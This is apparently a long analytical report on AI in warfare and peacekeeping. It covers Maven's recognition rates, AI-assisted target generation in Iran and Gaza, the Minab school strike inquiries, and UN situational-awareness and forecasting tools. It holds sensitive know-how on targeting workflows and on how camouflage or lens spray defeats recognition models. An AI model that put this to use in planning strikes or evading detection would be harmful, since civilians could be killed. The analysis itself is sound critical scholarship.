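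Conley described people as on the loop, but nobody can read a warning in the two seconds before it goes out. The tool could send a false warning that diverts an aircraft from its mission, or pass on a secret that should have stayed at the higher level. Conley gave no figures for either kind of error. A few false warnings may be acceptable for a crew in range of a missile, but false entries on a target list are much harder to justify.

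### Recognising targets in new conditions

The most often cited recognition rates for Maven are 60 per cent for the software and 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times gave these rates in the present tense in March 2026 and added that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It took the numbers from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites Bloomberg for a narrower result, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven's rate falling to 30 per cent in snow.

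The measurements therefore date from April 2024 at the latest and concern tanks. Over two years, people retelling them replaced "tanks" with "objects" and snow with adverse conditions in general. Snow halved Maven's rate, which does show a large distribution shift. But York gives no rate for soldiers in snow, who presumably also did worse, so it isn't known whether the gap between people and software widened.

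A model that is worse than a soldier at spotting tanks may still help the soldier. If both checked every image and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss a tank 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the soldier alone. The drawback is that somebody has to examine the model's false alarms, and neither article reports how many there were.

Other public results for military recognition systems vary widely.

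| When and where | What the system looked for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017, Middle East | People, vehicles and buildings in drone video | About 80 per cent accurate after a week |
| Early Maven trials, Somalia | Objects in drone video | More than half of detections wrong |
| 2021, US Air Force experiment | Targets | About 25 per cent accurate, with 90 per cent stated confidence |
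| By April 2024, place not given | Tanks | About 60 per cent, or 30 per cent in snow |
| 2026, Ukrainian front | Targets for drones, mostly camouflaged | Fewer than half caught |

The first two results come from different places and may use different measures, which could explain why they seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports the 80 per cent figure, while *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that most early detections were wrong. If a model marks 80 of 100 real vehicles but also marks 90 rocks and shadows as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, and 53 per cent of its detections are wrong.

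In Somalia the software also analyzed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using it. The Maven team then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust how the software displayed its findings. Later, during a live raid, the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This shows that a tool with a poor average can still detect something its users miss, though one case can't establish how often that happens.

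The Air Force experiment failed more dangerously. Major General Daniel Simpson called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Kreps suggests that services could let staff act at once on high-confidence identifications and require human review of medium-confidence ones. Under that rule, staff using the 2021 system would have acted at once on identifications that were wrong about three times in four. A confidence threshold protects people only if someone has checked, under current conditions, that identifications made with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time.

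### Ukraine and Gaza

Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to the country, snow or tanks. The American team collected new satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

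By May, the XVIII Airborne Corps was often passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term the Americans chose to avoid saying "targets". It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest, or about one every five and a half minutes. These figures again measure only volume. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described approving the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer might work like that because the suggestions were nearly always right, or because there was no time to check them.

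Ukraine's experience suggests that military software can be fixed quickly during a war. Engineers made a poorly adapted system useful within about three months, and developers of Delta, Ukraine's own battle-management system, later delivered updates in days while units were fighting. However, York describes Maven's results in Ukraine as mixed. Such fixes also depend on new images of the enemy, so an army that lost its drones and satellite links could no longer make these fixes.

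Russian troops responded by hiding. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are still camouflaged. He gave no count of trials, but his low estimate is more believable because suppliers usually have reason to exaggerate their products' abilities. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator to protect civilians.

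Matviyuk thinks that automatic targeting works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Those conditions may fit Iran's fixed military installations better than the Ukrainian front, so his estimate shouldn't be applied to the Iran campaign. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make Maven's algorithms lose track of a ship. Officers told Manson they would accept more risk at sea because a miss there would hit water rather than people, as it would in a city.

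Today's Maven is probably better than these rates suggest. CSIS reports that by all accounts its performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, and Stanley told Congress that AI often sifts large amounts of data more accurately than an analyst alone. Neither gives a recognition rate. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Without a newer field measurement, commanders can't predict how Maven will perform this winter from the 2024 figures, which illustrate how badly snow once affected it.

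Public claims about Israel's AI systems in Gaza are mostly about volume. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year, which is a 730-fold increase. A team reviewing targets one at a time could spend about a week on each at the old rate, but only 14 minutes at the new one, even working around the clock. The figure doesn't account for any reviewers Israel may have added, or show how many of the 100 were valid military targets.

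Kreps notes that public reporting doesn't establish what data Gospel, one of the Israeli systems, uses. If commanders can't trace which data led to a recommendation, they can't reliably explain a strike afterwards or correct the cause of a mistake. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, argues that AI let Israel attack more targets than its military could responsibly process. The volume figures are consistent with his view, but investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one to confirm it.

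### Faster strikes and the outcome of the war

Steckler found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success. He compared the 13,000 targets struck there to the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties over Vietnam, which also proved a poor measure of progress. Manson noted in April that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran despite striking so many targets. She cited Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, who had said that targetry is no substitute for strategy.

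This finding is a judgement about one war, which nobody can rerun without Maven. With slower targeting, the campaign might have gone worse, or commanders who could strike fewer targets might have chosen them more carefully. The finding still refutes the idea that faster targeting is enough to win.

Defenders of decision support can reply that a tool should be judged by the task it serves. CSET takes this approach in its case studies of ammunition supply and air planning, where it asks whether software could make each process faster and more flexible, with fewer staff, without losing quality or human judgement. Software that an officer uses to resupply an artillery battery has worked if the right shells arrive before the guns run out, even if the government chose unattainable war aims.

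The reply is convincing for Transcom's summaries and for the special operations warnings. It is weaker for targeting, partly because officials have claimed much more for it. Stanley told Congress that the war was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was no longer whether it works. Because he offered the war as proof, it is fair to judge his claim by how the war went. A targeting tool can also influence strategy, because a government that can hit 1,000 targets in a day may find it easier to order another day of bombing than to decide what the bombing is meant to achieve.

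Even by the narrower standard, most of the important results are missing from the public record. For targeting, these include the share of targets that staff identified correctly, how long reviewers spent on each, and how many they rejected. The Pentagon may already have much of this information, since Manson was told that Maven tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace a decision through the system. Outsiders are unlikely to see it soon because, according to Kraus, Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

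## The school strike at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, and staff had used the Maven Smart System to help draw up the day's targets.

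The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings. Most public information about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials who described the inquiry to reporters. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026 that cites more than two dozen current and former officials. An earlier article, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other.

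### How a school stayed in the target database

In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate school entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly painted buildings, a football field and markings for children's activities. Military Times, citing Reuters, reported that the school also had a website and was active on social media. The school was still less than 100 yards from the naval installation.

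People familiar with the inquiry say that in 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, analysts reviewed the same building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the two now run side by side. GAO described MIDB in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs". Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. A school recorded there as a naval base could therefore appear on a target list and be missing from the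 no-strike list.

Old records were a known problem. A former senior intelligence official said that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the military began updating several thousand targets there, and updating the critical ones alone took more than a year.

The New York Times reported that officials who worked on the Iranian targets used seven-year-old images. Those images would date from about 2019, after the football field had appeared in commercial pictures. Either the official images were older than reported or less clear than the commercial ones, or someone mistook the school for a military building despite seeing it clearly. A newer photograph might not prevent that kind of mistake, though it would solve the problem of old or unclear images.

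### The days before the strike

According to The New Indian Express, officials told Bloomberg that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Maven cut work on the proposed target lists from hours to minutes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the sites Maven recommended for the first day included the school's.

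Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target. All five groups started from the same wrong record, and officials say that confidence in it stayed high throughout, so the five reviews offered little more protection than one. If each group had had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing the error, it would have got past all of them only about 3 per cent of the time.

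CNN's sources give a less forgiving account. Three said that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The two accounts differ on whether anyone had reason to check again, but they could both be true if commanders saw so many warnings about old records that they stopped treating age as a reason for doubt.

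Two further checks might have prompted a second look. The first was target vetting, in which officials examine the intelligence behind a target, new images, and any disagreement about what the target is. US doctrine makes this step optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, vetted targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether Centcom used the optional process.

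The second was a review by civilian-protection staff. After fatal strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress ordered the Pentagon in a 2019 law to reduce civilian casualties. The Pentagon later set up teams that help commanders confirm that targets are military, compile no-strike lists and choose smaller weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). About 200 people once did this work. Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one before the command refilled a handful of posts. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

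### The missiles and the death toll

The provincial governor said the missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The UN mission says two hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the first weeks of the war, says three missiles hit the compound as a whole and between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

The more detailed death tolls nearly agree. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports a toll of 157 from the UN mission and 156 from Minab's prosecutor. The prosecutor's breakdown lists 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155, one short of the stated total. Amnesty International also counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

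Earlier figures are higher. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported on 12 March that Iranian authorities had told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports this as the number of people killed, while SAN reports it as the number of children killed and adds 14 teachers, for a total of 182. One of them has probably confused the total number of deaths with the number of children killed.

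The condition of the bodies may explain some of the remaining difference. Outlook India reports, without naming a source, that searchers recovered more than 1,000 remains and no intact bodies, so early counts could easily include the same person twice. Lists of names are more reliable, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group spent months documenting the victims' names and ages. There is still no final official count.

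### The Pentagon's inquiry and the UN's

By 11 March a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to unnamed officials in a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, assigned the full investigation to an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted it in April. In May Cooper acknowledged that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in June that it might never be possible to determine fault. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

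The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own conclusions on 17 September. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a news story on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. It argued that US forces knew they ran a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

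The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to infer what American officers knew. The mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The White House dismissed the findings, and the Pentagon said its own investigation was continuing. The finding of recklessness is much stronger if commanders overrode warnings about old records, as CNN's sources say, and weaker if every reviewer sincerely believed the record and had seen no warning. The Pentagon's unpublished findings could help settle which is true.

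### Disputes over AI's part

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Centcom staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality.

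If Palantir is right about its contracts and Bloomberg's sources are right about the staff, some staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. That would be automation bias by omission. Palantir has since developed functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, but not that the company had a duty to supply it earlier.

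It is also unclear what Maven did when it "recommended" the site. It may have taken the site from the target database and ranked it, or a language model may have flagged it as important. An image model could also have mislabelled the building as military, but the officials traced the mistake to the database. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which could be true in all three cases.

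Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military officials blame people, saying that analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The article argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. Reuters had found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. But the argument assumes that someone would tell the model to search, and there is no sign that anyone had given Maven that task.

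Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that reliance on outdated imagery was common. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards, which require further work after the first image of a possible target. Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven before he led the JAIC, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely find people for it in 2017, he said, so the shortage of people able to catch such errors began well before Hegseth's cuts.

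heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a view between these positions, in which old data and a greatly accelerated, software-supported process caused the strike together. This fits the reported facts best. The wrong record had done no harm for years, because nobody was attacking Minab. Once the war began, software could put the site on a list in minutes, but it did not make the check on the ground truth any faster.

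### Which failures better software could have prevented

People in this debate often confuse two improvements, a more accurate model and an automatic cross-check. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes with the information it receives, while a cross-check compares each target with outside sources such as public maps and alerts a person if they don't match.

| Failure | Would a more accurate model have prevented it? | Would an automatic cross-check? |
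|---|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a base | Only if someone had told it to compare the record with recent images | Probably, if it included websites and business listings |
| The 2019 note was in an unlinked tool | No, unless the model could read that tool | Yes, because the same fact was public |
| Part of the vetting was optional | No | Perhaps, by giving officers a reason to vet this site |
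| Few civilian-protection staff remained | No | In part, but it would not have advised on weapons or on who was nearby |
| Staff had days to approve over 1,000 targets | No | Yes, if people had time to follow up the alerts |
| Staff expected Maven to find old data | No, and a better record might have increased their trust | Yes here, but staff might then trust it where maps are incomplete |

Most answers in the middle column are negative because a model's accuracy depends on its input. A perfect image model given a picture from 2013 would correctly identify a building inside a military compound. Linking the databases would have helped more than improving the model, and it requires no AI.

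The case for a cross-check is much stronger. Some targeting experts have proposed one using sites such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI-agent project in June. The Minab evidence concerns the school's website and business listings, so checking a map alone would have worked only if the map showed the school.

Such a check need not slow a campaign much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites. A check that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 would produce about 59 alerts. At half an hour each, people would need about 30 hours to examine the alerts, compared with 500 for the whole list. The check would still miss the tenth site, so it could not replace ordinary vetting.

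An alert also has to stop the strike until somebody clears it. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting systems already produced warnings about old records and commanders went ahead. Another warning that was just as easy to override might have changed nothing. Automatically removing every flagged site would also be a mistake, because an enemy could protect a missile depot by listing it online as a school. A person would have to study recent images for long enough to tell whether an open area is a playground or a parade ground.

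The short schedule made this harder but not impossible. If an analyst needs an hour to recheck one site, 1,000 sites would take 1,000 hours, or about 14 analysts working around the clock for three days. The North Korean update took far longer because it required new satellite images and other intelligence. For Minab, commercial images from as early as 2018 already showed a school.

### One strike and the rate of error

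If the officials' accounts are accurate, the Minab strike shows that a correct observation can sit in one part of an intelligence system for more than six years while another part supplies wrong information, and that several layers of human review can fail to catch the error. Better recognition software does not prevent this. The old Syrian records suggest that the weakness existed before Maven, although Maven allowed staff to act on many more records at once.

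One strike is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur. If the school was the only wrong site among the more than 1,000 targets American forces hit that day, the error rate was below 0.1 per cent, but other errors may have gone unnoticed. Reporters investigated Minab because so many children died there. A strike on an empty warehouse that the IRGC had left years earlier would have attracted little attention, and the Pentagon might have counted it as a success.

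The case also cannot show whether AI made such errors more or less likely for each target. Staff compiling a target list by hand in the same few days might have made more mistakes, but they might also have produced a much shorter list. If Maven left the error rate unchanged but let the force strike ten times as many sites, the force would still have struck ten times as many wrong ones.

Investigators could estimate the error rate by drawing targets at random from the whole campaign and comparing each record with images taken just before the strike. Even if 300 checks found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or about 130 wrong sites among the campaign's 13,000 targets.

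## AI in peacekeeping missions

Peacekeeping missions use software mainly to learn where civilians are in danger, so a wrong database entry is more likely to leave a village unguarded than to put a school on a target list. Missions also have few people to send to these places. More than 61,000 peacekeepers from 117 countries served in 11 missions in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025). A shortage of money has forced thousands to go home since that autumn, according to WAM's *UN Chief calls for peace operations overhaul amid global crises* (2026).

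### How a UN mission is commanded

The Security Council sets a mission's mandate, and a civilian, usually a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, heads the mission. A force commander leads the troops and a police commissioner leads the police. Governments lend these troops to the UN, which directs their operations, but the governments remain responsible for discipline and can withdraw their soldiers. A force commander therefore has less authority over a battalion than a general has in a national army.

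*Responsible Management and Use of Data in UN Peace Operations* (Oksamytna, 2023) describes the offices that supply information to these leaders. A joint operations centre monitors events around the clock, merges reports from the whole mission and manages crises. A joint mission analysis centre studies threats to the mandate, and the military has its own intelligence branch, known as U2. These offices don't always share what they know. Units gain status from the information they give the mission's leaders, which makes some reluctant to pass it to other units (Duursma and Karlsrud, 2020, *Predict and prevent*).

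The need for the host government's consent also limits the data a mission can collect. Host states have mostly agreed to aerial observation, but some have tried to restrict the UN's use of technology (Sarfati, *New Technologies and the Protection of Civilians in UN Peace Operations*, 2023). Britain complained to the Security Council in September 2026 that such restrictions on equipment reduce situational awareness (FCDO, *The United Kingdom stands ready to work with the UN*, 2026). In Mali, the mission needed two years to set up free telephone hotlines, partly because the government was slow to approve them. The resulting gaps in the data are harder to correct for than gaps caused by fog, because a government has most reason to keep drones away from places where its own forces are mistreating people.

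Armed groups also change sides and aims. In June 2025, six groups in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), signed a commitment to stop fighting and support disarmament. A model trained on the previous year's attacks would classify a column of their fighters as a threat, even if they were walking to a disarmament site.

### Databases, maps and a radio listener

Most software in UN missions is not AI. The Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise (SAGE), which the UN began introducing in 2015, is a shared database of incidents. When a patrol hears of a kidnapping, for example, staff enter what happened and where, and the joint operations centre manages the record. Other staff can then count and map kidnappings without rereading months of written reports. By 2023, all peacekeeping missions except those in Western Sahara and Lebanon used SAGE.

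The mission in Mali, which closed in 2023, built a dashboard that pulled data from SAGE three times a day. Its staff used the dashboard to check whether incidents that harmed civilians were linked to troop rotations, and found no link. However, the data could have missed one. If an incoming battalion patrols less in its first weeks, it will hear of fewer attacks, and the drop in reports could cancel out a real increase in attacks.

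The entries vary widely in quality. Sarfati found that parts of the same mission often defined civilians, incident types or perpetrators differently, and sometimes entered the same incident twice. In the DRC, staff logged hundreds of incidents a day, and one officer managed the data. The Mali mission set up an informal committee to verify entries jointly, but this took a lot of time.

Unite Aware combines SAGE with patrol plans, maps and dashboards, and is the closest thing a mission has to a common operating picture. *Action for Peacekeeping*, an account by the UN force in Cyprus (UNFICYP), adds that Unite Aware can track vehicles and other assets in real time. In Cyprus it also shows the positions of cameras in the buffer zone between the two sides. These functions use ordinary databases and mapping, though a mission could add machine learning to them.

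Accounts differ on how well Unite Aware has worked. The United Nations calls the 2018–2019 pilot in the Central African Republic successful. Sarfati reports that too little training, a lack of dedicated staff and poor planning for maintenance made it hard to fit the platform into the mission's daily work. The UN later tried again with more staff in the same mission and in Cyprus, where the head of mission began to use the platform's charts in decisions. Unite Aware needs high bandwidth, and Cyprus has good internet connections and a fixed buffer zone, which make it a much easier place to use the platform than the eastern DRC. Sarfati found no clear results for the protection of civilians by 2023.

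The project that introduced the platform in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan had an approved budget of $876,376 for 2024 and 2025. That is less than a thousandth of the ceiling on the Pentagon's Maven contract, though the UN budget covered only deployment, not building the software. The United Nations says in its project description that the work significantly strengthened situational awareness, but it gives no measurement, such as how long incidents took to reach the operations centre before and after. The UN's *Enhancing Situational Awareness in UN Peacekeeping (Phase 2)* lists four more missions for 2026, the mission in the DRC and three observer or disengagement missions in the Middle East and South Asia.

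Unite Wave, which uses AI, records local radio, transcribes and translates it, and helps staff analyse the result. Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025) reports that Unite Wave supports missions in the Central African Republic, the DRC and Lebanon. Radio matters because many people in these places have no internet access and broadcasts can spread hatred before an attack.

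An earlier UN system in Uganda is an example of such a tool. Spokane Public Radio's *Turn On, Tune In, Transcribe* (2016) describes small receivers, built around a cheap Raspberry Pi computer, that picked up radio broadcasts. Speech-recognition software transcribed them, and staff searched the text for words such as "flooding". Ugandan stations broadcast an estimated 7.5 million words a day, far more than a small team could listen to. Recording the broadcasts was easy, but developing the transcription software took two years.

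The transcripts contained many errors. Stellenbosch University's *Using machine learning to support humanitarian development and relief efforts*, an account by the software's academic developers, explains that the system still worked because speakers repeat important words. If the software recognises a word half the time and a talk show uses it five times, the software will catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. It would have only an even chance of catching a threat that someone makes once. If it has never learned a dialect's word for "attack", it will miss every use. Human analysts listened to the original clips to remove false detections, a step the developers considered essential.

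Support for local languages is uneven. The Ugandan system recognised 34,415 words of Luganda but only 14,381 of Acholi. People in the DRC speak more than 200 languages. UNDP's *Voice-a-Thon*, a page about a project to collect voice recordings, says AI tools still support Lingala poorly, although more than 20 million people there speak it. This can threaten a mission's impartiality as well as its accuracy. If the software transcribes one community's stations well and its rival's badly, the mission will find more hate speech on the first community's stations even when both broadcast the same amount, and most of its complaints would then be about that side. Staff could check for this by having speakers of each language transcribe the same number of hours by hand, then comparing the software's error rates across languages.

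| Tool | What it does | Does it use AI? | What is known about its performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Stores incidents and activities | No, though a model can learn from its records | Widely used, with inconsistent entries |
| Unite Aware | Combines incidents, patrols and maps | Not for its core functions | Hard to adopt in the Central African Republic at first, better received in Cyprus |
| Unite Wave | Transcribes, translates and analyses radio | Yes | In use in three missions, with no published error rates by language |

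Missions also monitor social media with commercial tools, some of which use AI. Sarfati found that missions used them mostly to analyse events afterwards, because the tools couldn't locate a threat precisely enough for a patrol to respond. None of them could read WhatsApp, which carries much of the false information in many conflicts.

### Predictive peacekeeping

Duursma and Karlsrud want missions to go beyond recording violence. In what they call predictive peacekeeping, a model trained on the incidents in SAGE forecasts where and when armed violence will occur, and the mission's leaders move personnel accordingly. Their definition includes this response, so forecasting alone does not qualify as predictive peacekeeping.

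Duursma and Karlsrud argue that the records in SAGE now make it possible to forecast attacks. SAGE covers rising tensions, troop movements, abductions and protests as well as killings, and a model might identify combinations of these that tend to come before an attack. Previously, missions mostly relied on groups of experts to assess risks. Duursma and Karlsrud consider some of these methods very good and want to add forecasts to them rather than replace them, partly because staff who rely on data alone may lose their knowledge of the place.

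Three years later, Sarfati was more sceptical and wrote that the existing data could support analysis of past events or general trends at best. The two positions differ mainly over how good the records have to be. A language model can now partly improve the records by reading the text of an entry, suggesting a standard category and flagging probable duplicates, but it can't add attacks that nobody reported. Challenges Forum also expects AI to help missions with inconsistent data.

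Researchers outside the UN have tested conflict forecasts on events that had not yet happened, so no one could fit a model to the results. In one public competition, the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) research project asked teams to predict how deaths in conflicts involving a government would change in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of the entries did better than the average entry. This result is weak evidence for predictive peacekeeping, because the forecasts were monthly and left out fighting between communities, while a force commander may need to know which village to visit on a given day.

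### Why most warnings would be wrong

Forecasts have the same problem as alerts about armed people in a town where few carry weapons: attacks are so rare in any one place and week that even a good model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mission covers 100 districts for ten weeks, or 1,000 district-weeks, and that armed groups attack civilians in ten of them. A model catches 80 per cent of the attacks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the quiet district-weeks. The number of warnings is

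0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 8 + 49.5 = 57.5.

About one in seven of the model's warnings is right (eight of about 58). Its overall accuracy of about 95 per cent does not reflect this, because a program that never gave a warning would protect nobody and still be right in 99 per cent of district-weeks.

The warnings are still informative. The chance of an attack in a given district that week is 1 per cent overall, 14 per cent if the model gives a warning, and about 0.2 per cent if it does not. A commander who has to leave most districts without a patrol would want to know which ones have no warning.

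With two patrols a week, the commander could send 20 over the ten weeks. Patrols sent to random districts would be present for an average of 0.2 of the ten attacks. Choosing districts at random from the model's warnings would raise that to about 2.8, or 14 times as many, but peacekeepers would still be absent from more than seven attacks.

A simple rule might do better than the model. Violence often recurs in the same places, so a commander could send a patrol wherever there was an attack the week before. If four of the ten attacks followed that pattern, the rule would give about ten warnings, four of them right. Ten patrols could follow up all of them, leaving the other ten free. The model detects twice as many attacks as the rule, but its warnings are spread over too many districts for the commander to send patrols to them all.

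The comparison changes if the model ranks its warnings by probability and the highest-ranked ones are right more often. A mission should therefore judge a model by how many attacks it correctly predicts among the warnings the mission can follow up, and compare that number with the simple rule's. The rule can never warn of the first attack in a quiet district, when people are least prepared, so a model that caught a few of those attacks might be worth having even if its total score was no better.

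Before sending patrols, the commander can also check warnings with community liaison assistants, local mission staff who work with village security committees. Suppose telephoning them rules out 80 per cent of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses one of the eight real warnings. About 17 warnings would remain, seven of them correct, and 20 patrols could cover them all. In this example, local knowledge adds more protection than a considerably better model would. This check depends on people answering the telephone and being safe when they do.

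### Incidents that nobody records

Peacekeepers hear about more incidents near their bases. Duursma and Karlsrud cite a comparison of UN records with media reports in Darfur, which suggested that the UN's data were less complete in areas without peacekeepers. The output of a model trained on such data therefore partly reflects where the UN has been.

Suppose two districts each have ten attacks a year. Staff record nine of them in the first district, where they are near a base, but only three in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first district three times as dangerous. If the mission then sends more patrols there, it will learn of the tenth attack too, and the next version of the model will overstate the difference slightly more. An ordinary test wouldn't expose the mistake, because testers would score the forecasts against the same incomplete records.

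Duursma and Karlsrud recommend adding reports from the media and liaison assistants. These sources have biases too. Telephone reports come disproportionately from young, urban and relatively wealthy people, and Oksamytna notes that women often have less access to technology. The mission in the DRC gave SIM cards to local security committees to reach more people, but some areas have no signal.

Budget cuts are widening the gaps. In April 2026 Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Security Council that base closures and reduced air support were creating blind spots and weakening early warning, allAfrica reported. In Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, drone warfare had forced the mission to abandon key positions, including a logistics base. When a base closes, recorded incidents nearby will probably fall even if the violence continues, so a model can wrongly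 show the area as calm. The same error can occur when jamming cuts off an army unit. A mission that uses forecasts would need to retest them after every large closure.

A partial remedy is to record where people looked as well as what they found. If no attacks are reported in a district, the incident count is zero whether four patrols went there or nobody did. Unite Aware already holds patrol data beside the incidents, so missions that use it could distinguish these cases without AI. Doing so would also give commanders a reason to send an occasional patrol to a district with a low forecast, to check whether the forecast is right.

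### Warnings that change what happens

Peacekeepers who act on a forecast of an attack may prevent it, which makes the forecast's accuracy hard to judge. If a patrol arrives and the armed group stays away, the record will show a warning followed by no attack, just as it would after a false alarm. A model retrained on those records could learn to treat the signs it had correctly recognised as harmless. The group might also attack the next village instead. The mission would then count one success and one surprise attack, although it had only moved the violence.

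Warnings can also make violence more likely. If people learn that the mission expects an attack from a neighbouring community, some may flee and others may strike first.

Missions could partly separate these effects from ordinary errors. A commander with six equally serious warnings and two patrols has to leave four districts uncovered in any case. If the commander chose which districts to patrol by lot and recorded the result, analysts could later compare violence in the districts that received patrols, in those that didn't, and in their neighbours. They would need many weeks of data because attacks are rare. Choosing by lot would be wrong if staff had good reason to think one village was in greater danger. Missions could keep the results in the planning and assessment system that UN Peacekeeping describes, where they already collect data on the effects of their work.

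### From a warning to a patrol

Duursma and Karlsrud cite an inspection report that found missions took an average of 2.8 days to react to attacks on civilians. They could respond faster or slower to a warning. If they took the same time, they could act in time on a forecast made a week ahead, but not on a call about armed men an hour away.

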